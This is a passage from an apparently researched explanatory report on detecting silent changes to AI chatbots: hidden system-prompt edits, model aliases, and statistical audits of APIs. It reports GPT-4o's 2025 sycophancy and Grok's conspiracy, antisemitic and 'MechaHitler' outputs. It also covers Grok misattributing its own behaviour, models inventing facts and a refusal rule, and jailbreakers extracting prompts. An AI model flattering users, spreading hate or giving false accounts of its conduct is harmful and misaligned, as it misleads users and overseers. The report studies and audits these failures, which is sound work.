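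Agent Hypervisor's *Thinking Depth Regression* (2026) found that Claude Code's average number of files read per edit fell from 6.6 to 2.0 from mid-February. A model that reads less before it edits is more likely to break something it hasn't seen. The analysis also estimated that the amount of reasoning had dropped by about 67% by late February, and linked the worse results to Anthropic's decision to hide the reasoning from users, which took effect between March 5 and 12.

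Boris Cherny, of the Claude Code team, replied on the forum Hacker News as bcherny that hiding the reasoning changed only what users saw, not how much the model reasoned, and that the missing text had probably skewed the analysis. This is a good objection to blaming the hidden text, but it doesn't explain why the model read fewer files or why the decline began weeks before the text disappeared. The analysis had also allowed for missing text by estimating the length of hidden reasoning from a coded signature attached to each block. In the 7,146 blocks whose text was still visible, the signature tracked the length closely, with a correlation of 0.971.

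Laurenzo was right that Claude Code's behaviour had changed, and right to suspect the amount of reasoning. Two of the three causes Anthropic gave involved the model reasoning less or losing its earlier reasoning. The dates don't fit InfoQ's conclusion that the symptoms in Laurenzo's analysis closely match all three causes. Anthropic added the length limit two weeks after Laurenzo posted the analysis, and the bug began only in the last days of the period the analysis covers. The lower effort setting came in early March, too late to explain a decline in February.

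A better candidate for the February decline is adaptive thinking, which arrived with Opus 4.6 on February 9 and lets the model decide how long to reason. Anthropic's explanation doesn't list it as a fault, but Cherny named it as one of two changes that could have affected the results. The new model could also have changed how many files Claude Code read, regardless of how long it reasoned. All the logs came from work on one compiler, a program that translates code into machine instructions, and a change in the team's tasks could have had a similar effect. The analysis is strong evidence that the team's sessions changed, but it can't separate these causes.

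Many users were angry that Anthropic had seemed not to believe them. Nolan reports that the company at first implied nothing was wrong and users were largely to blame, and that some felt "gaslit". Anthropic rejected the charge that it hadn't been open. Part of the dispute arose because the company had announced the lower effort setting, so it could point to a known change while the bug was still undiscovered. But an on-screen notice doesn't guarantee that users understand a change. One programmer told Cherny that they had learned of the new default only after output quality "nosedived", and that they lost about a day of work as a result.

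Some of the other evidence from that spring was weaker. Nolan cites tests by the security company Veracode, but they don't show a decline. Opus 4.7 introduced a vulnerability in 52% of programming tasks, and the older Opus 4.1 did so in 51%. Many users also suspected that Anthropic was saving computing power. Anthropic admitted that demand had stretched its infrastructure, and lower effort does use fewer tokens, but neither fact shows that Anthropic made the change for that reason.

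Session records can narrow down the cause much further. In another exchange, Cherny, again posting as bcherny, read five transcripts that a user had identified by their feedback numbers. The company's records showed that every request had used high effort, which ruled out the lower default effort as the cause. The model had done no reasoning in the turns where it invented facts, such as a version number, while the turns with deep reasoning were correct. Cherny suspected that adaptive thinking had given the faulty turns too little reasoning and suggested a setting that turns it off. The user could test this by rerunning the same tasks with adaptive thinking on and off.

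## How do hidden system-prompt changes create and remove failures?

A provider can create or remove a failure by editing its chatbot's hidden system prompt. The edit can take minutes, usually reaches every user of the product at once, and leaves the model's name unchanged. So when a failure disappears overnight, the model itself may not have changed.

Neumann, Pi and Singh (2026), in *Who Controls the Conversation?*, note that a provider can change a prompt instantly by editing its text, whereas retraining a model takes longer. Their example is Claude's published prompt, which within months went from allowing some creative writing on sexual or violent themes to prohibiting graphic versions of it. A user who got a story one month and a refusal the next might easily have thought that Anthropic had replaced the model.

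An edit can also remove a wrong answer without changing anything the model learned in training. In August, Willison (2026) quoted a notice in Claude Opus 5's prompt about export controls and a related suspension that came after the model's training data ended. The notice includes an instruction not to deny that the suspension happened. Anthropic's updates to its chat prompts don't apply to the API, so the same model could still give the wrong answer there.

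Memory, routing and plan limits differ between users, so comparing accounts can reveal their effects. But a system-prompt edit usually changes everyone's answers at once, as a new model would. If an instruction to keep answers short made the overdose more likely, adding it to the system prompt would start affecting both the parent and the journalist within the same hour.

### Three changes to Grok in 2025

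Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, replies to posts on Musk's social network X when users tag it. Changes to its instructions caused three public failures in 2025.

In February, users asked Grok who spread the most misinformation and told it to show its reasoning. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reports that the reasoning mentioned an instruction to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. On February 23, xAI cofounder Igor Babuschkin blamed an employee who had previously worked at OpenAI and said the company reversed the change as soon as users pointed it out. *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025) reports that nobody had approved the change.

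Reversing the edit didn't bring back the old answers. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) describes tests in April in which Grok no longer named Musk and Trump as major sources of disinformation, although xAI said the prompt had stayed the same. The Decoder suspects that xAI was also using other controls, such as further training. Grok can search X and the web, so different search results could also explain the change. A tester who knew only that the prompt had been restored would have wrongly expected the February answers to return.

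On May 14, at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time, someone changed the prompt of Grok's reply bot on X. For several hours that day, people who asked it about a baseball player's salary or a streaming service's new name got replies about "white genocide" in South Africa, a far-right conspiracy theory. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* reports that the replies then stopped and many were deleted. Anyone who first tried to reproduce the failure the next morning would have missed it.

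Late on May 15, xAI said that an "unauthorized modification" to Grok's prompt had bypassed code review and directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. It promised to publish its system prompts on GitHub, tighten its reviews and monitor Grok's answers around the clock. Grok had also cast doubt that day on the number of Jews killed in the Holocaust. The Decoder suggested that this might be a side effect of the edited prompt, but by May 19 xAI had not said whether it was. To judge for themselves, outsiders would need to know exactly when xAI restored the old prompt.

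The July failure was the first real test of the published prompts. Over the weekend of July 4, xAI added two lines to them, telling Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased and not to avoid politically incorrect claims it could support. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reported in *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* that users were accusing Grok of leaning right by the morning of July 8. That day Grok praised Hitler, posted antisemitic replies and called itself "MechaHitler".

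In *54 posts tagged "system-prompts"*, Willison guessed on July 10 that the two lines added in the published edit had caused the failure. By then xAI had deleted the line about political incorrectness, in an edit that Neumann and colleagues date to July 9.

Late on July 11, xAI gave a different explanation, which Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reproduces. xAI said an update to other code had accidentally brought back old instructions at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7. They stayed live for 16 hours, until about 3 p.m. on July 8. This fits the times Czopek gives, since Grok's account began to disown its earlier posts at around that hour.

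To find the cause, xAI ran ablations, removing parts of the instructions to see whether the behaviour changed. It blamed three lines that told Grok not to be afraid of offending politically correct people, to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human and keep the conversation engaging.

In *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, Willison noted that the line about offending people appears nowhere in the history of xAI's published prompts. Willison attributed its absence to xAI updating the public files by hand. Outsiders could therefore check the wording and date of the weekend edit, but not whether Grok had received the instruction that xAI blamed.

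The timing supports xAI's account, because the published lines had been live for at least a day before the old instructions returned. But Grok had both sets of instructions after that, so the published lines may have contributed. The programmer Ian Bicking, quoted by Willison, doubted that a prompt alone could explain the behaviour, because a small edit doesn't make other companies' models act like Nazis. Ablations can show which lines triggered the behaviour in Grok, but not why it was so easy to trigger.

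Even during those 16 hours, a tester could have missed the failure. According to xAI, the instruction about tone made Grok go along with hateful posts in the same thread, so the same question in a fresh thread might have got a harmless answer. A tester using Grok's website might also have missed it, because the fault affected the bot on X, and the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) lists separate published prompts for the bot and the website.

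A rerun after July 9 would have tested several changes at once. xAI launched a new model, Grok 4, that day and edited the published prompts again on July 12 and 15, partly to fix answers to particular questions. Neumann and colleagues also mix up the May and July failures, attributing the July one to "unauthorized changes", which was xAI's explanation for the one in May.

### A week of flattery in ChatGPT

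In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o caused ChatGPT to flatter its users and endorse their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI changed the model, then the system prompt, then the model again within six days.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2, 2025), the update began to reach users on April 24 and had reached everyone by April 25. Late on April 27, OpenAI edited the system prompt to reduce the flattery quickly. On April 28, it began to restore the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

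OpenAI didn't publish either version of the prompt, but a well-known jailbreaker (someone who gets chatbots to break their rules) had extracted both. Willison (2025) set them side by side in *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts*. OpenAI had told the model to "match the user's vibe" in the old prompt, and in the new one told it to be direct and to avoid "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery".

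The leaked prompts were probably accurate, but comparing them showed only what OpenAI had changed, not necessarily what had caused the flattery. The old wording seemed to be the cause, especially since Aidan McLaughlin of OpenAI had written that the company launched with a system message that had unintended effects. OpenAI later said that the "vibe" line wasn't the cause and that the new prompt was a temporary workaround. Other observers reported that the line had been there for much longer.

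The shorter of OpenAI's two accounts, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the sycophancy to too much attention to short-term feedback. It lists better system prompts among the next steps but doesn't mention that OpenAI had already edited the prompt. Someone who read only this account would have credited all of Monday's improvement to the restored model.

The May 2 account traces the problem to training. OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial, including a reward for answers that users marked with a thumbs-up. Together, these changes had probably weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check.

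Suppose a tester had sent ChatGPT the same bad business plan every day that week and counted the answers that praised it. The table shows which system the tester would have reached.

| Time of the test | Model | System prompt | What a change since the previous row would suggest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wednesday, April 23 | Earlier version for most users | Old | (starting point) |
| Saturday, April 26 | Updated version | Old | The update changed the failure rate |
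| Monday, April 28, before the rollback | Updated version | New | The prompt edit changed it |
| Monday to Tuesday, during the rollback | Either version | New | Little, because the mix of models was changing |
| Wednesday, April 30 | Earlier version | Probably new | The rollback changed it |

A tester who compared Saturday with Wednesday, without testing on Monday morning, would have seen the combined effect of the prompt edit and the rollback. Separating the two effects required testing in the few hours between the changes, with enough reruns to detect a difference. If the edit had cut the rate of flattery from 60% to 30%, 20 reruns before the edit and 20 after it would typically have found 12 failures and then 6. Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of 0.11 for that result. With 50 reruns before and 50 after, 30 failures and then 15 would have given a p-value below 0.01.

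The other rows are also uncertain. OpenAI had already tried the update on a small group of users, so a few people could have seen the flattery before April 24. Based on McLaughlin's remark, another part of the prompt may also have changed at launch, in which case Saturday's result would mix two causes as well. Wednesday's system probably differed from the one a week earlier, because it combined the earlier model with the new prompt.

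Nobody outside OpenAI could have planned these tests, because OpenAI expected the update's effect to be subtle and so hadn't announced it beforehand. Someone who began testing on Wednesday and found little flattery might have concluded that people had exaggerated, even though the failure had been common four days earlier.

### How much do published prompts reveal?

Testers could date prompt changes much more easily if providers published every version, but few publish any. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, compared eight developers and found that Anthropic and xAI published system prompts, while OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba published none for their leading systems. In April 2026, Willison called Anthropic the only major lab that published the prompts of its chat products. xAI's files may have been out of date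 by then, or he may not have counted them.

Smaller companies that build products on other firms' models rarely disclose their prompts either, and the prompts differ a lot. *AISPA* (2026) examined 3,249 instructions from 88 commercial products. Some organizations averaged more than 60 user-protecting instructions per product, while others averaged fewer than five. A failure in one company's medical app may therefore be absent from another's, even if both use the same model.

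Anthropic's archive goes back to July 2024. For Haiku 4.5, for example, it holds the original prompt of October 15, 2025, and a revision of January 18, 2026. In *Claude's new system prompt really doesn't want to reproduce song lyrics*, Willison (2026) describes a public repository he built from the archive. The repository checks for new versions once a day and shows what changed in each. A tester can use it to see whether the prompt changed between a report and a rerun. But the entries carry only dates, so they can't show which prompt was running at a particular hour.

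The published text is also incomplete. Anthropic doesn't publish the prompts of Claude Code or Claude Cowork, and it publishes only a core prompt for chats. Willison noticed that the core prompt for Claude Fable 5.1 no longer mentioned a tool that lets the model end an abusive conversation. The chatbot could still describe detailed rules for the tool, which it attributed to separate blocks of text that the software adds for each feature.

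Patsakis, Argyropoulos and Alepis (2026), in *Configuration, Not Conscience*, estimated how much published system prompts leave out by comparing those of five Claude models with leaked versions. The published prompts averaged 3,080 words and the leaked ones 20,215. Most of the extra text covered tools, such as search and file editing. In four of the five pairs, 76% to 94% of the published five-word sequences also appeared in the leaked version, which suggests that the leaks were largely real. In the fifth pair, for Sonnet 4.6, the share was only 38%.

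A change in the unpublished part of the system prompt could affect a reported failure without appearing in the archive. If the parent's chatbot looked up the dose online, for example, the instructions for using search results might matter more than anything in the core prompt. An unchanged public prompt is therefore weak evidence that the full prompt stayed the same.

*Prompt Governance?* (2026), a review of research on system prompts, lists frequent edits among the things that make it hard to reconstruct which version of a prompt was active at a given time. The European Union's Code of Practice asks companies that sign it to include the system prompt in a report on each model, but a single copy wouldn't give testers a history of changes.

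### Extracted prompts and the model's own account

For most products, outsiders have to extract the prompt by getting the chatbot to repeat it, and it is hard to tell a real prompt from one the model has made up. When OpenAI launched a study mode in ChatGPT in July 2025, Willison tried several ways of asking for its prompt and got the same text each time. This is fairly good evidence that the text was real, because an invented prompt would probably have varied between attempts, although the model could have left out the same part every time.

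Asking a model for its system prompt can give ambiguous results, as it did with Grok 4 Heavy, a version of Grok that thinks for longer. When a user asked for the prompt, the model replied that it was unable to show it, which the user took as a sign that xAI was hiding the text. Willison later suggested that the website might have failed to display the prompt because it contained formatting tags, and that a copy another user obtained might have come from a web search that found the ordinary Grok 4 prompt. Nobody outside xAI could tell which explanation was right.

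Collections of leaked prompts are an even less reliable guide to when a prompt changed. Patsakis and colleagues counted the words added and removed between successive versions, and found an average of 1,319 per release for the Sonnet models in Anthropic's own archive, compared with 15,049 in a series of leaked Claude prompts from a similar period. One leak may include tool instructions that another lacks, so two leaks can differ greatly even if the provider changed nothing.

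A better check is whether an extracted prompt predicts the model's behaviour. In August 2025, someone extracted what looked like a hidden prompt that OpenAI adds to GPT-5 even in the API, and its first line gave the current date. Willison asked GPT-5 for the date through the API and got the right one, which the model couldn't have learned in training. He then supplied his own system prompt telling the model to speak French, and got the right date in French. These tests confirmed that the model received the date from somewhere, but they didn't confirm the rest of the extracted text.

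A chatbot's own explanation of its behavior is much weaker evidence. In February 2025, Grok's description of its instructions matched what xAI later admitted. In May, Grok gave the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci what it presented as the altered prompt, but Platformer warned readers not to trust it because chatbots make things up. On July 8, a post from Grok's account attributed its antisemitic posts to "an earlier model iteration", but xAI later blamed old instructions.

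A model can repeat its current system prompt because the prompt is part of its input, but it can't see last week's prompt unless someone supplies a copy. If the parent asks the chatbot today why it gave the overdose on Monday, the answer will be a plausible guess, perhaps based on what the parent suggests in the question. Asking for the exact text of the current prompt is more useful, provided the tester asks in several new chats with search turned off.

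### Testing the prompt separately from the model

A tester can check whether the prompt or the model is responsible for a failure by sending the same question to the same snapshot through the API, alternately with and without the known system prompt. If the failure appears only with the prompt, something in the prompt contributes to it. If the failure is equally common either way, the known prompt probably isn't the cause. When two dated versions of the prompt exist, the tester can compare them on one snapshot to see whether the edit alone could explain a change.

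The tester has to put the prompt in the system position. *Position is Power* (Neumann, 2025) gave six commercial models the same information about people from 50 demographic groups, either in the system prompt or in the user's message, and found that its position affected the outputs. The tester also has to fill in any placeholders. For example, the published prompt for Fable 5.1 has a gap where the software inserts the current date and time.

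The condition without a prompt may still contain hidden text. GPT-5's API supplied a date that no developer had sent, and xAI's published files include text that the company adds to Grok API requests. The known prompt may also lack unpublished blocks that the app uses. The test is therefore better at measuring the effect of a particular text than at recreating the app.

The New York Times used this method on Grok in 2025. According to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*, reporters sent 41 political questions through the API with system prompts xAI had used at different times. With the May 16 prompt, Grok declined to say whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016, because it lacked "neutral statistics". With the early July prompt, which told it to be politically incorrect, it answered that the left had been associated with more violent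 incidents.

By July 11, the updates had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half the questions and to the left on about a third, mostly those about social issues such as abortion, according to FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025). A version of Grok for businesses that runs without these instructions gave more neutral answers. The first update after the antisemitic posts had moved the answers clearly to the left, and xAI reversed this within days, according to heise online's *Grok AI drifts conservative following Elon Musk's recent "corrections"*.

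These results are good evidence that the prompts changed Grok's answers, provided the API served the same model snapshot for each prompt. They don't explain the antisemitic posts, because the old instructions xAI blamed were missing from its published history. A tester could now add the three lines xAI quoted, but not the rest of the text that came back with them.

A system prompt can also hide failures that are common without it. In *Chunky Post-Training* (2026), Murray, Qi and colleagues built a program that searches for ordinary prompts that make a model misbehave. For example, when asked "Is 5+8=13?", Claude Haiku 4.5 said the sum was incorrect and then gave 13 as the correct answer. The researchers took 45 prompts from each search, reworded each one 20 times, and collected 100 answers to every version. Through the API without a system prompt, the average failure rate was usually in the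 tens of percent.

When Murray and colleagues ran the search again with Anthropic's published system prompts included, the failure rates fell greatly, though not to zero. So someone who finds such a failure through the API may be right about the model, even though people who try the same question in the app rarely see it. It is hard to tell from the overall drop how much the system prompts change the failure rate for any single user prompt, because the two searches may have found different user prompts.

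The instructions may not fully explain the drop. In a separate experiment with Tülu 3, an open model that sometimes rejected true statements, Murray and colleagues put various example conversations before the question. All of them made the failure rarer, even those in which the assistant made the same mistake. A tester should therefore add a third condition, with irrelevant text about as long as the system prompt. If that text also removes the failure, the wording of the instructions may matter little.

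Other failures persist when the system prompt changes. *PersistBench* (2026), a test of how models use long-term memories about a user, replaced a system prompt in the style of ChatGPT's with ones in the style of Claude's and Gemini's. On a sample of 50 cases, the rate of sycophantic failures was 58% for GPT-5.2 and 100% for Grok 4.1 Fast under all three prompts. Grok's rate of another type of failure was 74% with one prompt and 64% with the other two, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

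These findings are compatible, because PersistBench exchanged one set of general instructions for another, while Murray and colleagues compared a long prompt with none. The prompts that the New York Times tested contained lines aimed directly at political answers. But a line can affect a failure without mentioning its subject, as the length limit in Claude Code's prompt showed. For the dose question, if the overdose rate is only 2%, each comparison will need hundreds of reruns, so it makes sense to test the whole edit first. To find the line responsible, a tester could then add or remove one line at a time, starting with any about medicines or children and moving on to those about length and style.

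## Can an outsider tell whether the model itself has changed?

An outsider can often tell that a system's answers have changed, but usually can't tell whether the provider changed the model or the software around it. The model's name isn't enough to tell. Statistical tests can detect small changes, but most of them need answers collected before the change.

### What a model's name promises

A program that uses an API sends a model name with every request, and the provider's software looks up which model the name currently refers to. The provider can point an alias to a new model by editing only its lookup entry. Every program that uses the alias then reaches the new model without any change to its own code.

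DeepSeek changed the model behind "deepseek-chat" again after the ten releases that Abraham and Bucknall traced. In April 2026, it announced that the name now pointed to V4-Flash with reasoning turned off and would stop working in July. According to *DeepSeek Chat (legacy alias)* (2026), requests using the name began to fail on July 24. A tester who had kept "deepseek-chat" in a script since 2024 would have tested a long series of models under one name before getting only errors.

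A model can change even when its name includes a version number and stays the same. When DeepSeek (2026) moved V4-Pro to general release in August, it promised "major Agent upgrades" and said that model names would not change. So "deepseek-v4-pro" probably referred to a different model after the release. A November 13 entry in DeepSeek's *Change Log* (2026) uses the name "deepseek-flash", which has no version number.

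A pinned snapshot gives more assurance because the provider commits to keeping the same weights behind that identifier. But the software around the weights can still change. Besides the parts Anthropic warns about, Abraham and Bucknall list search, tool access, the amount of reasoning and the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens.

A snapshot can also behave differently at another hosting company. By default, Microsoft's Azure service applies a content filter that OpenAI's own API does not. Hosts may also quantize a model, or store its weights with fewer bits, which makes it cheaper to run but slightly changes its probabilities. Of the seven hosts that Abraham and Bucknall examined, only Together AI disclosed the number format it used for each model.

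*the name is not the model*, a LessWrong forum post, compares two routes to what was nominally the same model. On one route, about one refusal in ten cited a numbered "STRICT REFUSAL" rule, although the logged system prompt contained no such rule; this never happened on the other route. The model may have invented the rule, or hidden software may have added it, and the person sending the requests couldn't tell which.

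Asking the model which version it is doesn't help much. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025), Cai, Shi and colleagues put identity questions to several open models 500 times each. The models could give their family name and developer, but they reliably answered fewer than 5% of direct questions about details such as size or quantization. When the researchers used a system prompt to tell other companies' models that they were Meta's LLaMA, the models usually said they were.

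### What providers disclose

Abraham and Bucknall's Silent Updates Scorecard (August 2026) measures how far public information can fill this gap. It scores nine companies that offer their own models through an API on 29 questions, such as whether they explain where an alias points and whether their safety reports name the exact version tested. Scores ranged from 8 for Meta to 23 for OpenAI, with an average of 16.4 out of 37.

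All nine companies used dated or otherwise versioned identifiers. Five documented a way to pin a snapshot, and two published a list of the snapshots behind their aliases. But none gave outsiders a way to match an API response to the version in a published safety evaluation. OpenAI's GPT-5 safety report, for example, gives results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", while the API offers dated snapshots such as "gpt-5-2025-08-07". The report doesn't say which snapshot produced the results. Anthropic came closest, stating in its Opus 4.7 report that it tested the final released snapshot. Outsiders still have to trust that the API serves that snapshot, because the provider fills in the model name returned with each answer.

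Seven of the companies also run a chatbot, and none disclosed which snapshot its chatbot was using. So neither the parent who got the overdose nor the journalist could learn from public documents which version had given it.

One author did all the scoring. The other checked whether the evidence supported the scores but didn't score the companies independently. The Scorecard relies on public documents and ordinary API access, so a low score doesn't mean a company changes its models more often than others. Meta's API was partly closed to outsiders during the study, which made some questions hard to check.

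*The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served*, a paper from the 2026 machine learning conference ICML, similarly found that none of 13 providers (seven developers and six hosts) consistently included all three of the following in their public documents: a named version of the evaluated model, a matching identifier in the API, and an account of which changes would lead to a new evaluation.

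Of the paper's four small probes of running systems, one compared languages, another repeated queries for 30 days, a third examined safety responses that redirect the user without refusing, and the fourth compared endpoints (the addresses to which programs send requests) that served DeepSeek V3. Rounding on busy servers can change answers over the 30 days, so the variation alone doesn't show that anyone replaced the model.

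Providers could make versions much easier to check. The hosting company Replicate identifies each deployment by a content hash, a short code calculated from the deployed files. Changing even one bit would almost certainly produce a different code. Abraham and Bucknall point out that a tester can record the hash and later send requests to exactly the same version. Someone who only sends prompts still has to trust Replicate to run the version it names, but the system shows that a provider can permanently tie a name to one set of files.

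### Asking the same questions on two dates

Without such identifiers, the simplest way to look for a change is to ask the same questions on two dates and compare the scores. *ChatLog* (2023), an early example, recorded ChatGPT's answers to fixed sets of questions daily and monthly.

A better-known study appeared in July 2023, when many users already believed that GPT-4 had got worse. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared OpenAI's March and June snapshots on tasks that included telling prime numbers from composite ones. GPT-4's accuracy on that task fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. The prompt included an instruction to think step by step. GPT-4's March snapshot followed it and wrote 638 characters on average, but the June snapshot usually answered with a single word.

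These figures come from a revised version of the study. The first version tested only prime numbers, so a model that called every number prime would have scored 100%. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor pointed this out in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* and tested the same snapshots on 500 composite numbers. GPT-4's March snapshot nearly always guessed "prime", and the June snapshot nearly always guessed "composite". They concluded that all the models were equally bad at the task and that the study had found a change in behaviour, not a loss of capability. A capability is something a model can do given a suitable prompt, while its behaviour is what it does with a particular prompt. Providers regularly change behaviour through fine-tuning, which is further training that takes relatively little compute.

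Chen and colleagues then added 500 composite numbers of their own, and the March snapshot still scored 84%. Both results can be right, because the two teams tested different composite numbers. Narayanan and Kapoor excluded numbers with any factor below 30 so that the models couldn't take shortcuts. Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random from all composite numbers between 1,000 and 20,000, more than half of which are even. The March snapshot could have identified the easy ones and answered "prime" for the rest. The June snapshot called almost everything composite, which scores about 50% when half the numbers are prime.

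Narayanan and Kapoor were right that the study didn't show a lost capability, but as they also noted, a change in behaviour can cause users just as much trouble. Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* reports that OpenAI had by then acknowledged that an update could worsen performance on some tasks even if most measures improved. The study isn't evidence of a silent update, though, since it compared two snapshots that OpenAI had openly named.

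An average score can also hide changes in individual answers. *RADE* (2026) suggests counting the requests whose outcome changed between version t and the next version:

D = Pr[g_t(x) ≠ g_{t+1}(x)]

Here g_t(x) is the kind of response version t gives to request x, such as an answer or a refusal. As the paper notes, D can't detect a change in an answer's content. If Monday's version recommended an overdose to the parent and Wednesday's recommended the right dose, both would count as answers and D would be 0 for that request. D can also be above zero when nothing has changed, because random sampling can make the same version give different kinds of response to the same request. A tester should therefore measure D between two batches from the same day before comparing two dates.

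### Comparing whole sets of answers

Model equality testing compares the text of the answers without judging whether they are right. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, collect several answers to each prompt from two systems, A and B. They then check whether an answer from A resembles one from B less than answers from the same system resemble each other. Their measure of similarity, k, counts the positions at which two answers have the same token. The distance between the systems is

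distance = (average k within A) + (average k within B) − 2 × (average k between A and B)

Suppose every answer is a single word, and A outputs "yes" 70% of the time and "no" 30%, while B outputs each half the time. Two answers from A match 58% of the time, two from B match 50% of the time, and one from each match 50% of the time. The distance is 0.58 + 0.50 − 2 × 0.50 = 0.08. If B also output "yes" 70% of the time, the distance would be zero.

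Even identical systems will show some distance by chance when the number of answers is limited. A permutation test accounts for this. The tester pools the answers to each prompt, splits each pool at random into two groups, recalculates the distance, and repeats this many times. If fewer than 5% of the random splits give a distance as large as the real one, the difference is statistically significant.

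System A can be the same API at an earlier date, or an open model's published weights running on the tester's own computer. Gao and colleagues used 25 prompts from Wikipedia, with an average of ten answers per prompt. The test's median power, meaning its chance of detecting a real difference, was 77.4% across several kinds of quantization and a hidden watermark. It nearly always detected when one model had replaced another, but it missed the change about a quarter of the time for some pairs within Meta's Llama family.

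In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 Llama endpoints run by nine companies, and 11 gave answers that differed from those of Meta's published weights. All of Together AI's endpoints passed. Liang, a coauthor, co-founded Together AI but says the company didn't see the research before publication.

Cai and colleagues got weaker results with the same test. Its power to detect quantization in three small models was below 20%. With larger models, when only a fifth of the answers came from the quantized version, its power fell to about 5%, no better than its rate of false alarms. So a provider that had moved only a fifth of its traffic to a new version could easily go undetected. Gao and colleagues' median covers a mixture of alterations, which may explain part of the difference between the two studies' results.

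The test can also react to trivial differences. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) found that one host's Mistral model failed every time because the host left out the space at the start of each answer. When the researchers put the space back, the test rejected the model only 21% of the time.

Passing the test proves little about prompts outside it. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), which used the method to check unofficial services offering well-known models, warns that a pass doesn't certify that a service is using the right model. A test using 25 Wikipedia passages might miss a change that affects only medical questions.

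### Checking an open model against a local copy

Zhu and colleagues' own test requires a trusted local copy of the model. For each of 100 ordinary prompts, the tester gets only one answer from the API and 100 from the copy.

The local copy then scores each answer by how surprising its tokens are. At each position, it ranks every possible next token from most to least likely. An answer's score is the average logarithm of its tokens' ranks. If the API's answer scores higher than 37 of the 100 local answers, with no ties, its percentile is 0.37.

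If the two models are the same, the API's answer is equally likely to fall anywhere among the local ones, so the percentiles for many prompts should spread evenly between 0 and 1. Percentiles that bunch up suggest that the models differ. To measure the bunching, the tester sorts the n percentiles from lowest to highest and calculates

ω² = 1/(12n) + Σ ((2i − 1)/(2n) − r_(i))²

where r_(i) is the i-th lowest percentile. The fraction (2i − 1)/(2n) is where that percentile would fall if the spacing were perfectly even. A large ω² means that the spacing is far from even.

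Zhu and colleagues varied the share of answers from an altered model between 0% and 100% and averaged the test's power over that range. The average was 86% to 90% for hidden system prompts that encouraged the model to break its rules, and 39% to 64% for 4-bit quantization. The test was useless for 8-bit quantization of two of the three models, where its average power was about 5%.

Providers would find it hard to recognise this test and treat it differently, because the prompts come from real conversations and each appears only once. The test also doesn't require answers collected earlier. If the parent's app used an open model, a tester could check today whether the host serves the published weights, but not whether it did so last Monday. The test can't check ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini models whose weights are secret.

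### Watching the probabilities

Some APIs return log-probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities of the most likely tokens, along with the answer. These can reveal a change too small to alter the text. For example, if the probability of a word rises from 60% to 65%, the log-probabilities show the change almost directly, while a tester would need well over a thousand answers from each date to detect it reliably from the words alone.

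Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, send the single letter "x", ask for one token in reply, and repeat this several times on each date. They average each token's log-probability for the two dates, then take the average size of the differences:

S = (1/n) Σ |a_i(before) − a_i(after)|

Here n is the number of different tokens and a_i is the average log-probability of token i. Rounding on the servers makes the averages fluctuate even when the model stays the same, so a permutation test is again used to check whether S is larger than chance would explain.

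To compare methods, the researchers altered five open models in 290 ways. With log-probabilities, an altered model scored higher than an unaltered one about 92% of the time, compared with 67% for model equality testing. Guessing would give 50%. The log-probability method could detect a single step of fine-tuning.

They then checked 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open models. They also asked hosting companies about earlier suspected changes. Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly. xAI and Fireworks didn't reply.

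None of the 37 detected changes was at OpenAI, whose 19 endpoints were monitored for a combined 6.9 years. By the rule of three, this is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.4 changes per endpoint per year, roughly half the average of 0.86 across all providers. But the live monitoring was much less sensitive than the laboratory test. It reported a change only when S was above 1, which corresponds to token probabilities changing by a factor of about 2.7 on average, so smaller updates at OpenAI could have gone unreported.

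The method can't show what caused a change. One alarm at the host Chutes probably came from a superficial tokenizer change, since the probabilities stayed the same while the tokens attached to them changed. A provider could also make answers shorter without altering the first token. Only 23% of working endpoints on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models, returned log-probabilities. Cai and colleagues' survey from March 2025 lists Anthropic among the providers that did not return them.

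### Prompts on the edge between two answers

A later method gets similar sensitivity from the text alone, by using prompts for which two first tokens are almost exactly tied. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) call these border inputs in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*. The method works because a lower temperature magnifies the gap between two tokens' logits. When the gap is 0, each token has a 50% chance at any temperature above 0. Suppose a small update raises the gap to 0.01. At T = 1, the leading token's probability rises only to 50.25%, a change almost impossible to notice. At T = 0.001, it rises to more than 99.99%. If the gap had started at 2, the leading token would have appeared practically every time at that lower temperature, both before and after the update.

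To find border inputs, the researchers sent many one-token prompts three times each at the lowest temperature and kept those that got more than one answer. They then recorded 50 answers to each of five such prompts. At every later check, they sent each of the five prompts three more times and measured how far the mix of answers had shifted from the original 50.

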